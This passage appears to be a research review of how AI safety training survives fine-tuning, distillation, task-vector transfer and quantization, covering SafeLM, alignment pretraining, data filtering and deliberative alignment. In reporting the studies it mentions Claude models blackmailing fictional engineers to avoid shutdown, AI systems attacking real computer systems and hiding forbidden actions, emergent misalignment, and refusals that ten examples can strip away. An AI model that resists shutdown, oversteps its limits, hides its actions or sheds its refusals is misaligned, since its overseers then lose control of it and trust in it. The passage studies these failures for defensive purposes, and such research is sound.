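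In a harder test, the aligned teacher still realigned the students using the kind of harmful text that had misaligned them, presumably because it assigned higher probabilities to different words. Unlike ROPD, the two-teacher repair described earlier, this method doesn't need harmful prompts. However, the measure of harm leaves out refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had stopped refusing would start again.

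Realignment was nearly complete, but misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models return to safe behavior more easily because of their extensive earlier safety training. Filtering may also contribute to the difference, since the researchers filtered only the misaligned teachers' replies.

To separate the teacher's effect from the text's, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B students on one misaligned teacher's probabilities for text that another misaligned model had written. When the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, students gave harmful replies 52.8% of the time after training on its own text and 51.7% on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical model's. The kinds of prompts that led to harmful replies also depended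 mainly on the teacher. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determines its size.

These results support the claim about direction, but the claim about size is too simple. Changing the teacher altered the rate by a factor of three or four, while changing who wrote the text had little effect. But the data had a large effect when the prompts changed, as they did with mathematics.

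### Why refusals often fail to pass

The theorem applies to good and bad traits alike, so a safe teacher could in principle pass on its refusals through harmless data. This often fails, and no published study seems to test directly why. The most likely reason is that the teacher and student don't share a starting point. In the experiments where students lost refusals, the teacher was usually a larger model or came from another company. Askin and colleagues used teachers and students that came from the same assistant, and safe behavior passed between them at least as well as misalignment did.

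Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the teacher may not pass on anything that protects refusal. The theorem concerns how the teacher has changed from that starting point. If the student already refuses as often as the teacher does, that change need not include anything that would protect the student's refusals. Meanwhile, the student trains on thousands of helpful replies, which can weaken refusal by themselves.

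The two kinds of study also use different standards. If a student names cats 42% of the time instead of 8%, it has clearly inherited a trait, but a student that refuses only 42% of harmful requests is unsafe. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, student models gave harmful replies at roughly 54% to 80% of their teachers' rate. If refusal passed on in the same proportion, a teacher that refused 98% of harmful requests would produce a student that refused between 53% and 78%.

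Refusal may also be harder to transfer because it depends on the request. A fondness for cats can affect any answer, whereas a model with useful refusals must refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The student that learned a similar conditional rule, answering in French after female names, followed it less than a quarter of the time.

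## Safety trained in during pretraining

Nearly all the safety behavior described so far came from post-training, and ordinary further training often weakened it. Developers can also include safety material in pretraining. If the elasticity hypothesis is right and models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, safety behavior learned at that stage should be harder to lose.

Testing whether safety training lasts longer when it happens during pretraining is expensive, because researchers have to pretrain several models that differ only in their safety data. The few existing experiments use models with at most about seven billion weights. They suggest that early safety training does last longer, but the reason may be the large amount of safety data rather than its timing.

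### The training text for SafeLM

SafeLM is an open model with 1.7 billion weights. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe how they prepared its training text. They started with the kind of web pages and other data used to train SmolLM2, an ordinary open model of the same size. Two classifiers scored each document's risk from 0 (safe) to 5, and the document kept the higher score.

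Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3, in forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new versions were meant to keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. One original page consisted mostly of captions for a postcard of a 1920 lynching. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

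Maini and colleagues turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into educational articles, so that the model would also see the moral lessons outside conversations.

The researchers inserted copies of a special warning token at random places in the unsafe text that remained in the data, equal to 5% of that text's length. Safe text never contained this token, so the model learned to associate it with harm. An optional search procedure uses this association when the finished model writes. At each step, the procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

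### SafeLM after training on school mathematics

For comparison, Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on ordinary web text. Before post-training, this model gave harmful completions to 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for SafeLM. After the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, both models fulfilled almost no harmful requests. The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how the result changed as they added each kind of safety data to pretraining.

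| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Removing unsafe text alone did not help and may have made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. By their own figures, the rewritten documents lowered the rate by 10.2 points and the educational articles by 5.1, though they credit the articles with the largest gain. They added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the gain from each might have differed in another order.

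The added safety data had almost no effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with ordinary text and 42.9% with the rewritten documents, dialogues and articles. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although they mention a modest effect elsewhere in the paper.

A later comparison confirms that SafeLM's safety lasts, but SafeLM's general ability looks much worse in it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SmolLM2 the same post-training as SafeLM and then fine-tuned both on GSM8K. Their main subject is passing SafeLM's safety on to other models, which the next section covers. The arrows in the table show the change from before the mathematics training to after it.

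| Test | SafeLM | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success rate | 0.62% → 2.19% | 3.12% → 15.00% |
| TDC, attack success rate | 0% → 0% | 2.00% → 20.00% |
| JailbreakBench, attack success rate | 0% → 1.00% | 5.00% → 17.00% |
| AdvBench, attack success rate | 0% → 0% | 0.19% → 4.62% |
| Average attack success rate | 0.16% → 0.80% | 2.58% → 14.16% |
| General ability before mathematics training | 27.42% | 48.00% |

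Shang and colleagues attribute the gap in ability to safety pretraining. SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. But the model that Maini and colleagues pretrained on ordinary text scored only 27.4%, so most of the gap probably comes from other differences between SafeLM's pretraining and SmolLM2's, such as the amount of text.

This also weakens the safety comparison in the table. A model that barely beats guessing may fail to write a useful harmful answer even when it complies, which would lower its attack success rate. The original experiment is better evidence because its two models were about equally capable.

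SafeLM also held up better when the new training data was partly harmful. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics examples with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the models on 500 other unsafe questions. SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 38.4% of them after training on mathematics alone. SafeLM gave harmful answers to only 23.2% when a fifth of its training data was harmful, and to 40.8% when two-fifths was.

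The amount of safety text, rather than its timing, may explain these results. SafeLM was trained on far more safety text than post-training normally includes, and nobody has given an ordinary model the same amount after pretraining. Maini and colleagues tried adding the warning token only during post-training, and that model's attack success rate was about 30% after mathematics training. However, they describe its pretraining as standard, so it presumably also lacked the rewritten documents, dialogues and articles.

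### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI, from research papers to films about killer robots. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might pick up expectations from this text about how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each.

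They wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions for which a model picks the bad action. The model only chooses between two answers, so the rate doesn't measure refusal or what the model would do with real tools.

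For 2,671 of the questions, other AI models wrote thousands of documents per question about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. When the researchers added one of these sets throughout training, it made up about 1% of the text. They also tried adding documents only during midtraining, a last stage of 50 billion tokens with higher-quality text, or only in a short extra stage after that. All the models then received the same post-training. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents.

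| Added documents | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, most text about AI removed | | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AIs behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| AIs behaving well | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| AIs behaving well | Extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| AIs behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AIs behaving badly | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
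| AIs behaving badly | Extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Good examples had a large effect that mostly lasted through post-training. The results were similar on 1,503 questions without matching documents, so the models hadn't simply memorized answers. On those questions, adding good examples throughout lowered the rate after post-training from 29.2% to 9.6%.

Adding the good documents only at the very end worked almost as well (15.2%) as adding them throughout pretraining (13.2%), and took only a tenth as much synthetic text. Tice and colleagues describe this extra stage as the last 1% of base-model training, though its one billion tokens are closer to 0.2%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit with an existing base model, without pretraining it again.

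Early examples may still have a more lasting effect. During post-training, the misalignment rate rose by 4 points in the model trained on good examples throughout, 14 points in the one trained on them at the end, and 18 points in the one trained on them during midtraining. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to their post-training data, which covered misuse by people but not misbehavior by AIs.

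The model that read the bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the model that read no added documents. Citing 2025 work by Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to target in post-training. They could do only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

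Adding good examples reduced general ability somewhat. After post-training, the model without added documents averaged 49% on seven tests, compared with 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for the model with good examples only in one of the later stages. With good examples throughout, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%, while scores for following instructions did not change.

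OLMo-3-7B, an open model that Tice and colleagues tested for reference, did about as well on these questions without any of the added documents, with a misalignment rate of 15.2%. It differs from their models in too many ways for us to know why, but its score suggests that adding such documents isn't the only way to reach a low rate.

### Harmless and harmful training after alignment pretraining

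Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models further on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, and the models did not return toward their base versions, which is evidence against elasticity in at least one setting.

The result is weaker evidence that alignment pretraining makes a model's alignment more durable. Models trained without good examples also kept their rates, so this training evidently wasn't harsh enough to distinguish durable alignment from fragile alignment. The multiple-choice questions also came from data the models had already seen, which may have made the test easier.

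The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned four of the models on harmful data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and none resisted it consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

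### Missing knowledge and the tendency to refuse

Filtering did little to improve behavior in these experiments. It didn't strengthen SafeLM's refusals, and removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. Filtering is better suited to keeping a model from learning dangerous facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

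The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, but the models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Removing a refusal is easier than restoring missing knowledge because the model already has the knowledge it refuses to share. An attacker only has to train the model to stop refusing, and in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten examples were enough. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find text that contains it and train the model on enough of that text for it to learn the details. O'Brien and colleagues quote 2023 work by Jain and colleagues that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

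A test by Shang and colleagues shows the difference between hidden and missing knowledge. They compared a filtered model with Zephyr-7B, an ordinary model that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge. They then trained both models on school mathematics, which contains no biology. Accuracy on questions related to biological weapons barely changed in the filtered model (24.6% to 25.2%) but rose from 28.1% to 36.3% in Zephyr. The mathematics can't have taught Zephyr any biology, so unlearning had probably left much of the knowledge in place.

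A filtered model may still attempt a dangerous request instead of refusing it, and get the answer wrong because it lacks the knowledge. If the user supplies the missing information, for example through a search tool, the model can use it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this weakness. No defense they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

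Filtering also can't prevent harms that don't require rare knowledge, such as writing a threatening message. A developer who later continues pretraining on biology papers might accidentally restore some of the missing knowledge.

### Claude's constitution and later reinforcement learning

The open-model experiments above leave out the long reinforcement learning that commercial assistants usually go through after their first fine-tuning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier alignment training lasts through some of this reinforcement learning. They work at Anthropic, whose earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down.

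Kutasov and colleagues think those models fell back on expectations from pretraining in situations that their safety training hadn't covered. To change those expectations, they trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them a short round of ordinary chat training. With a large, carefully made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This method is closer to the late stage in Tice and colleagues' experiment than to SafeLM, since the documents came after ordinary pretraining.

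To test whether the effect lasted, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had previously had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also been trained on the constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

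This was a gentle test, because the reinforcement learning used tasks designed to make the model more harmless, and even the version without the documents became better aligned. It can't show whether the advantage would survive long training on programming or other tasks that reward only success. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes a later project in which AI agents devised alignment training. It says the project did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

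Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from the company, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

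The two posts are compatible, because training can last without generalizing. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training models on dilemmas much like the ones in their tests generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

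## Moving safety to a different base model

The safety behavior a model learns, in pretraining or afterward, exists only in its weights. A developer that adopts a new base model can add to it the weight changes that turned the old base into an assistant, train it to imitate a safe teacher model (distillation), or repeat the safety training. Adding the weight changes requires no training, but the two bases must be closely related. Distillation works between less similar models if the developer can access the teacher's probabilities. Repeating the training works with any base, though the same data can make one base much safer than another.

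### Adding the old task vector

A task vector normally goes back onto the base it came from. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added it to a different version of the base instead:

θ(new assistant) ≈ θ(new base) + [θ(old assistant) − θ(old base)]

If post-training raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 in the old model, and the same weight is 0.31 in the new base, adding the 0.04 increase gives 0.35. The method assumes that post-training would have changed both bases in roughly the same way.

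Lin and colleagues tried this with the 8B versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0 vector | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 assistant | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
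| Llama 3.1 assistant | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

The vector turned the new base into a capable assistant, but its mathematics and general knowledge resembled the old assistant's more than the new one's. If refusals transfer the same way, the resulting model would refuse about as well as the old assistant. Lin and colleagues tested only ability, so their results can't confirm this.

The two bases must also be very similar. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues treated five saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, all from one pretraining run, as separate bases and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. Before fine-tuning, the final version solved 65.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Adding the vector from a version saved 6,000 steps earlier raised its score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% it reached with its own fine-tuning. Adding a vector from a much earlier version instead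 lowered its score to 17.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works best when models whose weights lie on the straight line between the two bases' weights also perform well.

A developer would notice a 48-point loss in mathematics, but a smaller mismatch might weaken refusals without changing scores on the usual ability tests, as happened in some quantized models. The new assistant therefore needs its own safety tests.

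### What the vector does for harmlessness

An earlier paper, *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), did measure safety. They trained the Llama-2-13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between the Llama-2 assistant and its base. They also fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers from GPT-4. They tested the results on 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories and used GPT-3.5 to judge the replies. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

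| Order of steps | Insults | Crime | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| Assistant, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Base, Chinese text, vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Base, Chinese text, fine-tuning, vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The vector made the fine-tuned model much safer. Without any fine-tuning, the base with the vector had an average toxicity score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the assistant trained further on Chinese text. A developer adding a language may therefore preserve more safety by training the base on raw text and adding the vector afterward. These tests measure harmful and toxic content, and Huang and colleagues don't report a separate refusal rate.

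However, some of this safety may depend on replying in English. With the vector but no fine-tuning, the model gave only 62.6% of its replies to the safety prompts in Chinese, and a second Chinese version of Llama gave only 20.9%. Halving the vector's strength raised the second model's share to 99.9%, but its rate of unsafe replies to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Fine-tuning that model on Chinese instructions before adding the half-strength vector resulted in 100% of replies in Chinese and only 1.5% unsafe. The fine-tuned model was already fairly safe without the vector, with 5.0% of replies unsafe.

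The subtraction also requires the old base model, which outsiders may not have. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the developer of Phi-3 and Phi-4 withholds the base versions for safety reasons. They instead train the assistant directly on the new language, average its weights with the original assistant's, and copy back the original weights for the chat template's special tokens. They report that this method scored more consistently than the chat vector on translated tests of truthfulness and hate speech.

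### Realigning unrelated bases

Two base models trained separately may have similar internal units in different positions. Suppose unit 1 responds to threats and unit 2 to dates in the old base, and the positions are reversed in the new one. A task vector that strengthens the response to threats in the old base would strengthen the response to dates in the new one.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the vector before adding it. Their method relies on the fact that the units in a layer can change places without affecting what the network computes, provided the next layer's weights change to match. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers and P is a matrix that reorders units, then

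W₁′ = P W₁

W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

gives the same output as before. The method searches for the reordering that makes the old base's weights line up best with the new base's, then applies it to the task vector. In a transformer, the design that language models use, it first pairs up the attention heads of the two models and then reorders the units within each pair. This keeps units from different heads from getting mixed together.

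Rinaldi and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. The new base correctly classified 46.0% of photographs of house numbers. Adding the vector without realignment lowered accuracy by 22.0 points, while adding the realigned vector raised it by 3.6 points. The old model had reached more than 95% after fine-tuning, so most of the skill didn't transfer. A safety vector that transferred this poorly would leave the new base with few refusals. Reordering also doesn't work when the models differ in the number or size of their layers, which rules out many changes of base.

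### Distilling safety into a new base

Distillation avoids this problem because it compares the models' predictions instead of their weights. Shang and colleagues used it to give ordinary base models the durable safety of SafeLM, the 1.7B model with safety material in its pretraining text.

The method is on-policy distillation, in which the student continues openings from SafeLM's safety data. The safety loss is the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at each token. For the student that shares SafeLM's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the loss covers only the student's 16 most likely tokens, with both sets of probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the student has begun to answer a harmful request and gives 80% probability to a token that continues the instructions and 20% to one that breaks off. If the teacher's probabilities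 are 10% and 90%, the loss is 1.36 and falls to zero once the student matches the teacher.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the training text. A safe teacher would seldom begin a harmful answer, so the student would get little practice at stopping partway through one. A progress check on one harmful request, for tools that collect email addresses, shows the kind of error that on-policy training can correct. After 250 training steps, the student apologized but still described some tools. After 500, it refused without describing any.

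The teacher is SafeLM's base version, so it can't teach the student to act as an assistant. Shang and colleagues therefore combine the safety loss with ordinary training on conversations:

total loss = 0.7 × loss(safety) + 0.3 × loss(conversations)

The conversations include safety examples, so the students also receive ordinary safety post-training. When the researchers removed the extra loss in an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the student's general ability declined and its safety became less durable.

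### Separating the teacher from the method

The main test used SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same tokenizer as SafeLM. Shang and colleagues again measured the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Safety training of SmolLM2-1.7B | ASR before mathematics | ASR after | Rise in points | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
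| On-policy, ordinary safe teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

The student that learned on-policy from SafeLM kept far more of its safety than the others, without SafeLM's low general ability (27.42%). The two middle rows are controls. One used the on-policy method with a teacher that had only ordinary safety post-training, and the other trained the student on text written by SafeLM. Neither gave a lasting benefit, so the gain depended on both SafeLM and the on-policy method.

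The off-policy control differed in two ways, using the teacher's text and forward KL, and either could have contributed to the worse result. The experiment also didn't include a student trained directly on SafeLM's safety text, which would show whether a developer needs a teacher.

All four versions looked safe before the mathematics training. At that point, the off-policy student had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the version with ordinary post-training, but after the mathematics training its ASR was higher. A developer who tested the models only before this training could have chosen the version whose safety was less durable.

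### Students with a different tokenizer

Models from different families split text into tokens differently. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, for example, while the Llama students split it into "ammon" and "ium". Comparing the models token by token would then pair up different pieces of text for the rest of the reply.

Shang and colleagues solve this with an existing method called GOLD, which groups tokens that cover the same text and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens within each group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.8, its probability for "ammonium" is 0.4, which GOLD can compare with the teacher's. Where the two vocabularies contain identical tokens, GOLD compares their probabilities directly. It sorts the remaining probabilities by size and compares those of equal rank.

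The next table gives the rise in ASR after mathematics training for each student. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the rise that distillation prevented.

| Student | Ordinary post-training | Distillation from SafeLM | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.58 points | 5.00 points | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.19 points | 9.87 points | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.19 points | 11.42 points | 29% |

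An older method that only compares sorted probabilities, position by position, worsened the 3B model's rise to 22.53 points, so matching the text is essential. Even with GOLD, the benefit was smaller in the larger students. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give little reason to expect a large benefit in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. On one of the four test sets, the distilled 8B model was slightly less safe than the one with ordinary post-training (18% compared with 15%).

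The only harmless fine-tuning tested on the text models was a single pass through GSM8K. The 1.7B student was also given the earlier test with partly harmful training data. With 10% harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 51.0% of the unsafe questions, compared with 57.4% after ordinary post-training. At 20% and above, the advantage disappeared. SafeLM remained much safer, so the student gained only part of its teacher's durability.

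Another experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also accepts images, and trained it on science questions after the safety step. Distillation from SafeLM held up better than ordinary safety training, even though SafeLM handles only text. ASR rose from zero to 8.8% with distillation, compared with 33.3% with ordinary safety training. The researchers don't report over-refusal for any of the students, and they leave further instruction training, merging, pruning and quantization to future work.

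### Repeating the same safety training

The ordinary post-training in these experiments also shows what happens when a developer repeats one recipe on several bases, because Shang and colleagues used the same data for all three students. After mathematics training, the average ASR rose from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.55% to 18.74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.47% to 16.66% for Llama-3-8B. SmolLM2-1.7B was the least safe of the three before the mathematics training and the safest after it, so an initial test on a new base is a poor guide to how long its safety will last.

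A larger comparison uses deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A reasoning model receives a request and the written rules that apply to it, then writes out its reasoning and a reply. The developer filters these examples, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains a student model to produce the reasoning and reply from the request alone, so the student must learn the rules. Reinforcement learning often follows.

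*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this method with seven teachers and six students. The paper calls each student's starting point its "base model", but all six were already assistants, so they differ in earlier post-training as well as pretraining. The table gives ASRs on three sets of harmful requests before and after training with one teacher, an 8B model that was itself a student of DeepSeek-R1. The paper doesn't give Gemma's starting ASRs.

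| Student | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.1% → 13.3% | 48.1% → 11.6% | 55.2% → 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.9% → 27.9% | 51.1% → 26.5% | 25.8% → 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5% → 20.0% | 24.8% → 25.0% | 29.7% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% → 13.0% | 35.4% → 9.8% | 29.7% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% → 18.5% | 18.7% → 11.0% | 24.9% → 8.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 39.8% after | 41.0% after | 30.5% after |

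After the same recipe, one student fulfilled 4.4% of the StrongREJECT requests and another fulfilled 30.5%. Neither a student's size nor its starting safety predicts the outcome well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B started at the same rate, but only the 14B model improved much. The smallest Qwen model did surprisingly well, perhaps partly because such a weak model often fails to write a usable harmful answer.

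The best teacher also varied from student to student. Llama-3.2-1B started with a StrongREJECT rate of 24.9%, which fell to 8.9% with the 8B teacher but rose to 45.0% with the 70B teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Pathmanathan and Huang call this mismatch the teacher-student gap. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but this didn't reliably make their students safer. Very small teachers could also weaken a student's general ability, and Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its own when it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights.

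### Tracing unsafe replies to the starting model

Pathmanathan and Huang also investigated why some replies were still unsafe. They sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first produced a harmful reply, more than half of the eight were safe. The students had evidently learned to respond safely but didn't do so consistently.

The researchers then compared each student with its starting model. The two models' next-token probabilities and activations were more similar on unsafe replies. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behavior came from the starting model and survived the new training.

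They used this pattern to choose among the eight replies. If h_trained and h_start are the two models' activations at the end of a reply, the method picks the reply with the lowest

similarity = cos(h_trained, h_start)

Averaged over all the teachers and students, choosing replies this way lowered the attack success rate by a relative 28% to 35%, depending on the test. Accuracy fell by 7.6% in school mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. The same method barely helped when the researchers compared ordinary assistants with their pretrained bases, so the pattern may be specific to deliberative alignment. The method also failed in some cases, such as Qwen2.5-7B with the 8B teacher, where it raised the StrongREJECT rate from 22.6% to 31.9%.

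The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that the unsafe replies came from the starting model. A safe reply in this setup usually contains reasoning about safety rules, which the starting model would rarely write, while a harmful reply may look like any other helpful answer. The method could be detecting that difference in style. A better test would be whether each student still fulfils the particular requests that its starting model fulfilled. Choosing the reply least like the starting model's could also favor needless refusals, which the researchers didn't test for.

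## Honesty after compression and further training

Most of the experiments so far measured refusal or harmful content. Tests of honesty measure several different things, and compression or further training may damage one and leave the others intact.

### Four things that honesty tests measure

One question is whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers often say that a model "knows" Galileo lived in Italy if they can tell from its activations that it treats the statement as true. Another question is whether the model gives the true answer when someone asks plainly. If it gives a false answer because it doesn't internally distinguish true from false, it is mistaken rather than dishonest.

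The third is whether the model still gives the true answer under pressure or misleading instructions. For pressure, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) states an exact condition. Let Q be a question, C the evidence in the prompt, and P a claim of authority, such as a user insisting that they are a professor and the answer is France. The model passes if its probabilities for each answer are the same with and without the claim:

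π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | C, Q)

A model could meet this condition by never changing its answer, so the paper also requires the answer to change when the evidence does. It counts failing either condition as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models also seem to represent sycophantic agreement separately from genuine agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found different directions for the two in models' activations and could strengthen or weaken each separately.

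The fourth is whether the model admits when it can't answer a question, such as what the square root of a banana is. As with refusal, a model can err in two ways, by inventing an answer or by claiming it can't answer when it can.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Many of these studies use TruthfulQA, the 817 questions about common misconceptions that Li and Lee also used. Its strictest multiple-choice score, MC1, counts a question as correct if the model finds the best answer more probable than every false one:

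p(best answer | question) > p(false answer | question), for every false answer

In another version, the model writes its own answers, and a judge rates how true and how informative each one is.

TruthfulQA mainly tests the second of the four things, and not very well. A model that has learned a myth as fact will fail without being dishonest. In the multiple-choice version, the tester only compares probabilities, so the model doesn't assert anything. In the written version, "I have no comment" counts as truthful for every question, and the usual prompt tells the model to give that reply unless it is certain. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) rated 60.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's written answers as truthful but only 27.5% as informative.

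### True and false statements at 4 and 2 bits

Fu and colleagues' August 2025 study is the broadest test of truthfulness in quantized models. It tests three kinds of truthfulness in chat models with 7 to 72 billion weights. For logical reasoning, the models label simple statements, and versions that contain "not", "and" or "or", as true or false. For common sense, they label 4,450 statements, some of them ambiguous or controversial. For resistance to popular falsehoods, the study uses TruthfulQA.

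The 4-bit versions use AWQ and GPTQ. The 2-bit versions use AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from shared tables. The results below are percentages of correct labels.

| Model | Version | Simple | "Not" | "And" | "Or" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit AWQ | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
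| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2-bit, one large table | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2-bit, two small tables | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16-bit | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4-bit AWQ | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
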